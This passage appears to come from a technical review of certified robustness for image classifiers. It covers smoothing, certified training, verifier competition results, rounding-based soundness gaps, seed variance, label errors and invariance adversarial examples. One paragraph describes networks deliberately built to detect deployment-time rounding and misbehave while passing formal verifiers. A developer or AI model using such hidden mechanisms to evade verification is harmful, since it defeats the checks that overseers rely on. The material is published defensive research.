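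Nobody knows p exactly, so the method samples many noisy copies and uses a lower bound on p that holds with high confidence. This limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the bound is then 0.99993, and R is about 3.8σ at most. A larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. At σ = 1, the highest level in the CIFAR-10 tests of *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the typical noise is as large as the whole range from black to white.

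The guarantee also applies to g, not f, so a system that relies on it must use g, which runs the network many times for each image. It is naturally an L2 guarantee, so to cover the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the L2 radius must be 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

Other kinds of noise suit other norms. With uniform noise, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* certifies 83.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 75.7% at 3.0, on a small Nvidia computer meant for use in devices. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a total change of 3.0 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only a quarter of one brightness step.

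### Training networks that are easier to certify

Two networks can give the same answers but differ in how easy they are to verify. Throughout the ball with ε = 0.1, the small network above has margin 2x₂ − 0.5, and so does a network with the single neuron h = ReLU(2x₂) and margin h − 0.5. Interval bounds failed on the first network, but they give the exact minimum margin of 0.1 on the second because it does not use x₁.

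Certified training pushes a network towards weights of the second kind. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each training image. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates the score ranges over the whole ball and reduces the error for the worst combination, in which the correct label gets its lowest score and every other label gets its highest. This makes the network easy to verify but usually less accurate, because training penalises it for combinations that no real input produces.

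Later methods try to lose less. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares several of them. CROWN-IBP adds linear bounds during training, SABR applies intervals to a small box around a difficult point instead of the whole ball, and MTL-IBP mixes the interval error with the error on adversarial examples. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses distillation, in which a network learns partly by imitating a teacher, here a network that withstands attacks but is hard to verify. The paper reports better certified models, but the method needs noticeably more computation during training or verification.

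Such training affects the radii that researchers attempt. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the standard L∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. It also reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The true share of images on which a network is correct and robust lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most the gap between them.

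A designer can also build the guarantee into the network. In a Lipschitz network, the weights are restricted so that the list of scores never moves further, in L2 distance, than the image does. The margin between two labels' scores can then change by at most √2 times the distance the image moves, so a margin of m at the image certifies an L2 radius of m/√2 without a verifier.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

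Lipschitz networks have some of the best results for small images. *LipNeXt* (2026) compares a new design with earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 network AOL Large has a clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged images) of 71.6% and a certified accuracy of 49.0% at an L2 radius of 108/255. SLL X-Large, from 2023, reaches 73.3% and 47.1%. LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than both, and higher certified accuracy at smaller radii, but AOL Large has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the 2025 network BRONet has a clean accuracy of 41.2% and a certified accuracy of 12.1% at the largest radius tested.

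These L2 results also imply L∞ guarantees. On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the L∞ ball of radius 1.95/255, so AOL's 49.0% also holds when every pixel value changes by up to almost two brightness steps. *Learning Better Certified Models* leaves the larger L∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 out of its comparison because it calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in that setting.

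ImageNet, with full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder. For the L∞ results in the same paper's comparison, researchers shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and used a radius of 1/255. Results at full resolution come mostly from randomized smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a 2020 method that combines smoothing with adversarial training and reaches a certified accuracy of 45.0% at radius 1.0 and 28.0% at radius 2.0. These radii are presumably in L2, since a radius of 1 would be useless in L∞. According to the 2026 paper, methods that first clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) do better, but take 9 to 12 times as long as its own method.

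An L2 radius of 1.0 is larger than 108/255, but ImageNet images also have far more values. A standard input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528, so a change of that size spread evenly over the image moves each value by about two thirds of one brightness step, which is invisible. The certified change to each pixel can be much larger if only a few pixels change.

### What solvers achieved in VNN-COMP 2025

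The competition instead measures how many difficult problems a tool can settle in a short time. The table gives the results of three tools on the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision transformer benchmarks, taken from Kaulen and colleagues. Each benchmark has 200 problems, and a tool can solve a problem by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
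| CIFAR-100 | 100 proofs, 29 counterexamples (64.5%) | 87 proofs, 25 counterexamples (56.0%) | 61 proofs, 25 counterexamples (43.0%) |
| TinyImageNet | 137 proofs, 38 counterexamples (87.5%) | 116 proofs, 37 counterexamples (76.5%) | 68 proofs, 35 counterexamples (51.5%) |
| Vision transformers | 125 proofs (62.5%) | 67 proofs (33.5%) | 83 proofs (41.5%) |

These solve rates are not certified accuracies, because the proposers removed the easy problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that basic linear bounds could already certify. In CIFAR-100, they kept a small share, around 18%, with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools. For the vision transformers, they removed both easily certified images and those with known counterexamples. Suppose basic bounds certify 40 of every 100 test images, and another 50 are mislabeled or broken by an attack. The benchmark would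 then draw only on the remaining 10, and a solve rate of 62.5% would mean a certified accuracy of about 46%.

The transformers' results are modest for other reasons too. Clean accuracy was about 60%, the radius was 1/255, and the designers had kept the networks shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, claimed proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, which at first put it ahead of α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claimed proofs had to conflict with a counterexample. When the organisers accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong. One of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

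Elsewhere the outcome depended heavily on the network and the size of the ball. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters and takes full-size ImageNet pictures, yet α,β-CROWN proved 17 of its 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change, and found a counterexample for the other. On the traffic-sign benchmark it proved none of the 45 problems and found counterexamples for 43. At least seven of the nine problems with the smallest radius therefore have counterexamples, so a network that reads 96% of German test signs correctly can evidently fail after a very small change.

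### Differences between the verified network and the deployed one

Verifiers usually prove theorems about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network in use rounds its numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues show that in double-precision arithmetic with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order can vary with the hardware and software, and on parallel processors it can even vary between runs.

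Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can correctly bound the exact network and still fail to bound the deployed one. They also built networks with a hidden mechanism that detects rounding effects and changes the network's behaviour in a particular environment. All the verifiers they tested accepted networks that misbehaved once deployed. Verifying at higher precision would not help, because the proof would still be about the exact network. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution.

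This attack needs a dishonest developer who knows where the network will run. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are tiny and change the label only where the margin is very close to zero. Even without an attacker, the VNN-COMP 2025 organisers found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but not on another, so they scored every tool twice, with and without the tolerance.

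Verifiers can also contain programming errors, which are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most benchmark problems. SoundnessBench is an exception. Every problem in it has a deliberately hidden counterexample, so any reported proof must be wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, and the scoring without a tolerance gave them points for these proofs.

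*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and constructs problems that are certain to be robust. In one construction, the first layers map the entire ball to a single point, so the output is constant over the ball, however large and complicated the later layers are. Another uses pairs of neurons whose difference can never be negative because both depend on the same quantity. A verifier that treats the two neurons separately may calculate a negative lower bound on the difference, for the same reason that intervals failed on the small network above. Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug.

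For these reasons, a published proof is best read as strong evidence about the deployed network. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want to require solvers to output a proof that a separate program can check. Checking these proofs would catch many errors in verifiers, but it would not account for the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic unless the proofs also covered rounding.

### Variation between training runs

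Certified results can also change a great deal when developers retrain the same network with a different seed, the number that sets the random starting weights and the random order of the training images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* describes ten MNIST networks that differ only in their seeds. All have a test accuracy of about 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. α,β-CROWN checked the same 100 test images for each network, with five minutes per image. At an L∞ radius of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Test accuracy barely predicted which networks would have more images certified.

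A second set of ten networks detects frost in images of the Martian surface. Their certified share varied less, with a standard deviation between 4.9 and 11.8 points depending on the radius. The study also split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 on the Mars images, so results on one test set would be a poor guide to which seed does best on another.

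The study compares these figures with 11 papers that claim to improve certified robustness. Their largest gains range from about 2 to 10 percentage points, and none of the papers reports a confidence interval, so some of those gains could be luck. The comparison is limited, however, because the ten-network experiments used only ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary much less. The study also chose radii at which the certified share falls from high to low, where small differences between networks matter most. Its MNIST radius of 0.007 is less than a tenth of the smaller standard radius in certified training.

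Despite this variation, a proof about a particular set of weights remains valid, but it does not carry over to the next version. If a manufacturer retrains a network on new data, its accuracy may hardly change while the share of images with a valid certificate rises or falls by tens of percentage points, so each release needs its own verification.

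## Does proving every dataset image robust show that the network perceives correctly?

Suppose a verifier with unlimited time proved norm-ball robustness around every image in a dataset. The network would then be correct throughout its operating domain if the balls covered that domain, the dataset labels were right, and the right label stayed constant inside each ball. The next section discusses label changes inside a ball. Coverage and label errors are easier to measure, and coverage is by far the larger problem of the two.

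### Perfectly robust networks that cannot see

A network that answers "cat" to every image is robust at every radius under the same-answer definition, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* uses. If the definition also required the correct label, the network would fail on every image that isn't a cat, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, where 10% of the images are cats, would be 10%.

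Memorisation is harder to rule out. A classifier that gives the dataset label inside each ball and answers "frog" everywhere else is provably right around every dataset image but useless on new images.

Real networks can come close to this. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer network whose neurons compute L∞ distances instead of weighted sums can reach 100% certified accuracy at radius r on any dataset in which images with different labels are at least 2r apart. It can do so as a nearest-neighbour classifier, giving each input the label of the closest stored image. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, so the theorem applies up to a radius of about 0.106, more than three times the usual 8/255.

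Nearest-neighbour classification by L∞ distance is barely better than guessing on new images. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) tested it and lists 81.77% for CIFAR-10 and 95.47% for CIFAR-100. The column heading calls these figures accuracies, but the text treats them as error rates, which is the only plausible reading because CIFAR-100 is the harder dataset. A network that computes this classifier could therefore have perfect certified accuracy on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and still label only about 18% of new images correctly.

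### How much of the domain do the balls cover?

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a smaller cube with sides of 16/255, so it fills at most

> (16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴

of the whole cube. The balls around 10,000 test images add four orders of magnitude, for a total of about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰. (Counting 8-bit images instead of volume gives about 10⁻³⁶¹⁸ for one ball.)

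Volume is the wrong measure here because almost every point in the cube is coloured static that no camera will ever record, and nobody needs a proof about it. Volume also exaggerates the benefit of a larger ball. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, even if the larger ball contains no additional photographs.

A more useful measure is the chance that a new image from the operating domain falls inside a verified ball. Researchers can estimate it by measuring how far images outside the dataset are from their nearest dataset images.

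*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured such distances on MNIST. For each digit, the distance between even the two closest images was well over 0.05, the largest L∞ radius in the 2021 verification competition. Images of different digits are further apart still. Yang and colleagues found no test image within 0.812 of a training image with another label. Verified balls around the training images therefore cover 0% of the test set. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that the balls still cover no test images at a radius of 0.2.

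Geng, Le and colleagues used two fully connected MNIST networks, with four and six layers of 256 neurons, and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. But the 0% figure depends only on the distances between images, so at these radii a faster verifier or a more robust network would not change it.

Verifying larger balls would help only if the balls reached new images before they reached a counterexample. In one published example, a test image of a 1 is 0.5294 away from its closest training image, but an adversarial example lies only 0.2 from that training image. The verifiable ball must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is less than halfway to the test image. Even the radius of 0.3 that researchers use in certified training on MNIST would be too small to reach the test image.

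The gap is so wide because L∞ distance depends only on the pixel value that changes most. In MNIST, moving the edge of a pen stroke by one pixel can turn a nearly black pixel nearly white. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes the L∞ distance between dataset images as always very close to 1. This is true of typical pairs, but the nearest pairs can be much closer together.

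For CIFAR-10, the published distances give only an upper limit on coverage. No test image is within 0.220 of a training image from another class, so any test image inside a ball of radius 8/255 must have a nearest neighbour with the right label. Coverage therefore cannot exceed the 18% accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier. The true figure is probably far lower, since random guessing already gives 10% accuracy, and any covered images are likely to be near-duplicates of training images.

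Yang and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion from the same separation between classes. They proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. Their classifier measures how far an input is from the complete set of images of each class and picks the closest class. Nobody has that complete set, and having it would amount to having the labelling oracle. Replacing it with the training images gives the nearest-neighbour classifier again. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* notes that separation between classes does not ensure that new images lie near the training images.

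### Neural activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues conclude that verifiers need a different kind of region. They propose to define it by what happens inside the network, using neural activation patterns. For the digit 1, the method works as follows:

1. Run every training image of a 1 through the network and record which ReLU neurons are active (positive output) and which are inactive (zero output).
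2. Choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99. Keep the neurons that are active for at least 99% of these images and those that are inactive for at least 99%, and ignore the rest.
3. The neurons that remain, with their usual states, form the pattern. An input follows the pattern if all of these neurons are in their usual states.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the network labels every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1.

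Fixing the neurons' states also makes the proof easier, because the verifier needs far fewer case splits. The verifier Marabou completed the proof for digit 1 at δ = 0.99 over the entire cube of possible inputs.

Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. The totals in the table are sums of the counts that Geng and colleagues give for each digit in the MNIST test set of 10,000 images.

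| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 84% is for digit 1 alone, where 959 of 1,135 test images follow the 0.99 pattern. Across all ten digits the share is 78%, also a large improvement on 0%, but the paper reports the whole-cube proof only for digit 1.

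The follow-up improves coverage by removing neurons from a pattern one at a time and keeping each removal if the verifier can still complete the proof. For the digit 0, this reduces the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raises the share of test images that follow it from 71.5% to 98.8%. The results for 1 and 4 are similar. The procedure needs one verifier call per neuron, but a randomised version takes about 30 calls and loses about five percentage points of coverage.

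Results are less encouraging for larger networks and harder images. On CIFAR-10, no usable pattern exists at δ = 1, so Geng, Le and colleagues combined looser patterns with a norm ball and considered only inputs that satisfy both. For each of seven images with known counterexamples, they tried to rule out one particular wrong label. At δ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.12, they succeeded for three. They describe the verified input space as 10³⁰⁷² times bigger, but do not report that it contains any more real images. For VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, patterns could only be estimated in the follow-up because verifying them was not feasible.

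The more basic objection is that these specifications come from the network under test. A verified pattern shows that whenever certain neurons are in certain states, the network outputs a particular label. Both the neuron states and the output label are facts about the network. If someone swapped the labels of all the 1s and 7s before training, the network would learn the swapped labels and develop matching patterns, and the proofs could succeed just as well. More realistically, the network might consistently classify one style of 7 as a 1. If those 7s follow the pattern for 1, the proof guarantees that the network will label them 1.

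The 24 cases in the table at δ = 0.99 may include such mistakes. Geng, Le and colleagues show several misclassified images that follow the pattern of a digit other than the labelled one, and argue that the dataset labels are wrong because a person would agree with the network. They may be right about those images, but a person still has to decide, so the pattern has not replaced the labelling oracle.

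Adding a pattern can also make the proof succeed for a ball that contains an adversarial example, because the proof excludes inputs that don't follow the pattern, even though the network still misclassifies the example. A deployed system could refuse to answer whenever an input follows no pattern, which would help flag unfamiliar inputs. With the 0.99 patterns, it would also refuse about a fifth of ordinary MNIST images. With the shortened patterns, it would refuse only 1% to 3% of images of the three digits above.

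### How many dataset labels are wrong?

A proof takes the dataset label as given, so any error in the label carries over into the theorem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for such errors in ten widely used datasets. For each dataset, they trained or obtained a model and flagged images whose labels strongly conflicted with its predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged image, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three agreed with it.

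They found errors in 15 of the 10,000 MNIST test images (0.15%) and 54 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (0.54%). The rates were 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the images that the models did not flag. The errors also include images whose correct label is unclear. For 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, the workers reached no majority on any answer, and only 18 had a clear replacement label.

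Relabeling the full ImageNet validation set gives an error rate about twice as high. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images with help from AI models. It found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any ImageNet class. In addition, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, so the choice of a single "correct label" is often arbitrary. The new labels are not final either, because the annotators were not experts on, for instance, snake species, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

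Label errors are more common in some datasets than others. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to get wrong, have a wrong label. Object detection datasets also have missing labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-annotated four datasets, including Pascal VOC and COCO, adding objects that the original annotators had missed and removing or correcting inaccurate boxes. If the annotators missed a pedestrian, a proof that a detector keeps returning the dataset's boxes would guarantee that it keeps missing the pedestrian too.

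A wrong label can make certified accuracy too low or too high. If the network classifies the image correctly, its output doesn't match the label, so the image counts as a failure. The image counts as a success if the network gives the wrong label throughout the ball, even though the verifier has then proved that the network is wrong about the image at the centre and probably about everything near it.

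Networks do repeat wrong labels. EVA-02, the most accurate model that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% on the old labels and 91.38% on the new ones. Of the images with a valid class, 4,150 had a wrong label. Based on its scores on the different groups of images, EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on at least 1,372 of them, about a third. EVA-02 has no robustness certificates, but a certified network trained on ImageNet labels could easily learn the same mistakes.

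For most verification research, though, label errors matter little. Even if all 54 wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images had certificates, correcting their labels would lower a certified accuracy of 49.0% only to about 48.5%. Label errors matter more on ImageNet, where their rate of 12% is large compared with certified accuracies of 45% and 28%.

### What certified accuracy says about new images

The case for certified accuracy does not depend on balls around dataset images covering new ones. A random test set also supports a statistical claim about the balls around new images. The relevant quantity is robust accuracy, which Yang and colleagues call astuteness:

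> A = Pr[f(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball around x],

where the image x and its label y come at random from some distribution. Each test image is one trial, and certified accuracy gives a cautious estimate of A.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, turns this into a guarantee. If a share c of n test images is certified, then with confidence 1 − α,

> A ≥ c − √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

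In the earlier example, 6,000 of 10,000 images were certified. At 95% confidence the margin is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, so A is at least 58.7%. This means that for at least 58.7% of new images from the same source, the network gives the image and everything in its ball the label that the dataset's annotators would have given the image. With only 100 test images, the margin grows to about 12 points.

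This claim covers images that nobody has verified, but it is justified only if the sample was drawn at random and was not used in building the network. For example, the memorising network above has 100% certified accuracy on its training images but at most about 18% on a fresh sample.

For unaltered scenes, however, ordinary test accuracy supports a stronger claim about correct perception than the 58.7% from verification. If the same network labels 9,000 of the 10,000 images correctly, the same formula shows that it labels at least 88.7% of new images correctly, without any robustness proofs. Verification adds information about the ball around each new image, which matters if an attacker might alter the pixels, but the distances above suggest that the ball contains almost no other photographs the system will encounter.

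A system could also run a verifier on each image as it arrives. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which defends certification, notes that "certification" means different things at different stages of the learning pipeline. A live image has no label, so certification can show only that the network's answer is stable, but an operator could still use it to reject fragile predictions.

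The statistical guarantee also depends on the sample's distribution and labels. It does not cover streets, cameras or weather that differ from those in the sample. Wrong labels can weaken it by up to the percentage of labels that are wrong, which is about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 but 12 points on ImageNet. It also weights all images equally, although some errors are much more dangerous than others. If one street scene in 10,000 shows a person in a wheelchair on the road, a network could miss every such person and lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A random test set of 10,000 images would have a 37% chance of containing no such scene.

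## Is the right label constant inside the ball?

A robustness proof shows that the network gives one answer throughout the ball. If the right answer changes within the ball, the proof also implies that the network is wrong somewhere in it. To find such changes, researchers have made small edits to images and asked people what they see. They found many in handwritten digits, at the large radii common for MNIST, and fewer in colour photographs, where the usual radii are much smaller. The number for photographs depends on how one counts images that people find unclear.

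### Invariance adversarial examples

An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer while the right answer stays the same. An invariance adversarial example changes the right answer while the network's answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a precise definition. If the network f labels an image x correctly, then x* is an invariance adversarial example at radius ε when:

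- x* lies in the ball around x: ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε;
- the network's answer is unchanged: f(x*) = f(x);
- the right label is different: O(x*) ≠ O(x), and x* still shows something that has a label.

In one example, changing 20 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly robust networks still classify it as a 3.

If a verifier has proved f robust on the ball, the network gives every image in the ball the same label as the original. An attacker can then show that the network is wrong without access to it, by finding an image in the ball that people label differently from the original.

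*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier that first turns pixels below 0.5 black and pixels above 0.5 white. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of up to 0.4 rarely moves one across the threshold, and the classifier is very robust in L∞. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes of brightness 0.4 to the black background, a person easily sees the change, while the thresholding removes the strokes and the network receives the same black-and-white image as before.

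### Distance–oracle misalignment

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different valid label. A radius just below ε*(x) would be ideal if every harmless change were smaller than every class-changing one. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than any image with another label, and misaligned otherwise.

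L∞ distance does not match how people label digits. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can change some pixel values by nearly 1 without changing which digit it is, while adding grey strokes of brightness 0.4 can turn it into another digit. At ε = 0.3, the ball leaves out the shifted digit, so a robust network may still misread it. Increasing the radius to nearly 1 brings in the shifted digit, but also the one with the grey strokes, which a robust network must then misread.

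The same holds for any image where a class-changing edit is smaller than a harmless one. Robustness at a radius below ε*(x) allows errors on harmless edits (over-sensitivity). Robustness at ε*(x) or above guarantees an error on the class-changing edit (over-invariance), so no single ε avoids both. Too small a radius is the safer mistake, because the network might still classify the harmless edits correctly without the guarantee.

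Other norms have the same problem. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of L2 size 19 replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird easy to recognise. Goodfellow's lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) use MNIST images to argue against L2. Under L0, L1 and L2, some images of other digits are closer to a given digit than a noisy copy of that digit is. L∞ does better on his examples, because faint noise is a small change in L∞ and the pairs of different digits are about 1 apart. But these are pairs of dataset images, and the grey-stroke edits are much closer to their originals.

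### Lemma 4: a perfect distance would already be a classifier

Researchers could look for a better distance than a norm. Lemma 4 in Tramèr and colleagues' paper states that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. For digits, the proof works as follows:

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Store one correctly labelled image of each digit, ten in all.
2. Take any new image x, for example a 7. Because the distance is aligned, every 7 is closer to x than any image of another digit. The stored 7 is therefore closer to x than the other nine stored images.
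3. Give x the label of the nearest stored image. The same argument works for every digit, so this label is always right.

Ten stored images would be enough for perfect digit recognition with an aligned distance, but 50,000 stored images gave only about 18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with L∞ distance. The converse of the lemma also holds, because a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance that is 0 between two images it labels the same and 1 between two it labels differently.

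Verification doesn't require perfect alignment, however. For the right label to stay constant in a ball around x, the radius only has to be smaller than ε*(x). Calculating ε*(x) exactly would require the oracle, but experiments with people can show that a radius is too large, or give some confidence that a smaller one is safe. The lemma is therefore compatible with small balls in which the right label never changes, even though it rules out an easy way to cover every harmless change.

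Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tried SSIM as an alternative to norms. SSIM is a similarity score, with a maximum of 1, that image-quality researchers designed to match human judgement. The score was 0.89 for two pictures of different animals but only 0.36 for a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. A threshold on SSIM would therefore include some edits that change the class and exclude some harmless ones, as a norm does.

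### Changing digits inside a certified ball

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often the ball around an MNIST image contains an image that people label differently. They used MNIST because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained networks to be robust at large radii.

The automated L∞ attack started with a test image and the training images of a different digit. It rotated the training images by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, and sheared and resized them to find the version closest to the test image. It then moved each pixel of the test image towards that version by at most ε. The L0 attack also started from the nearest transformed image, but copied into the test image only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit. Its successful images differed from the originals in 26 pixels on average. Each automated attack produced 100 images.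 One author also edited 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel's change.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label. The volunteers were reliable on unmodified digits. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

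| Type of change | Automated attack: label changed | Edited by hand: label changed |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues gives the same 55% and 21% for the L0 attack and the L∞ attack at 0.3.

These percentages are lower limits on the share of balls that contain an image with a different correct label, because a failed attempt to find one doesn't show that none exists. At ε = 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of images and the human editor on 88%, so the automated attack evidently missed many. The results at 0.3 matter more for verification, since that is one of the two standard radii for certified training on MNIST. On this evidence, about a quarter of the balls at that radius contain a digit that people would label differently, and any network certified on one of those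 balls will misclassify that digit.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for certification in 2019. It had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that radius, its labels matched the original MNIST labels 96% of the time, as expected from its certificate, but matched the human volunteers' labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-edited images, they matched the volunteers' labels 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing.

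The low scores follow almost directly from the certificate. A network that keeps the original label on nearly every image in the ball must disagree with people wherever they see a new digit. People changed their label on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones, so such a network should agree with them on about 63% and 12%. Any other network with the same certificates would do about as badly. The proof of 87% is still correct, but on these images it shows only that the network repeats the original label.

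On the images where people had changed their minds, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time at ε = 0.3 and 51% at ε = 0.4. A network adversarially trained (trained on attacked images) at ε = 0.3 agreed 0% and 16% of the time. These percentages come from small samples, because only successful attacks count. But when the team trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4, larger training radii led to less agreement with people. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than an ordinary one. Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped, but networks trained this way at large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

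### Photographs and smaller radii

One reply is that 0.4 is an extreme radius. At ε = 0.5, every ball contains the same uniformly grey image, so no network could be robust on two images with different labels. At 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten a black background to 0.4, which removes four fifths of the contrast. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 (about 0.03) is 13 times smaller.

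Sharif and colleagues tested intermediate radii with 399 online participants. Each participant gave each of 25 images one of ten labels. Some participants saw the original images, others saw ordinary adversarial examples, and the rest saw images altered to mislead people as well as the network.

| Dataset and size of change | Accuracy on originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Images made to mislead people |
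|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

On MNIST, participants were nearly as confident about the misleading images as about the originals, so most evidently saw a different digit. On CIFAR-10, their average confidence fell from above 4 on a five-point scale to about 3, which suggests many of the images had become unclear. The CIFAR-10 changes are also large. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is about 14 times 108/255, the radius at which researchers compare Lipschitz networks. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool people.

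Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a human study at 8/255. They had trained a CIFAR-10 network that was correct on 73.71% of test images under AutoAttack, a record at the time. An attack succeeded on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

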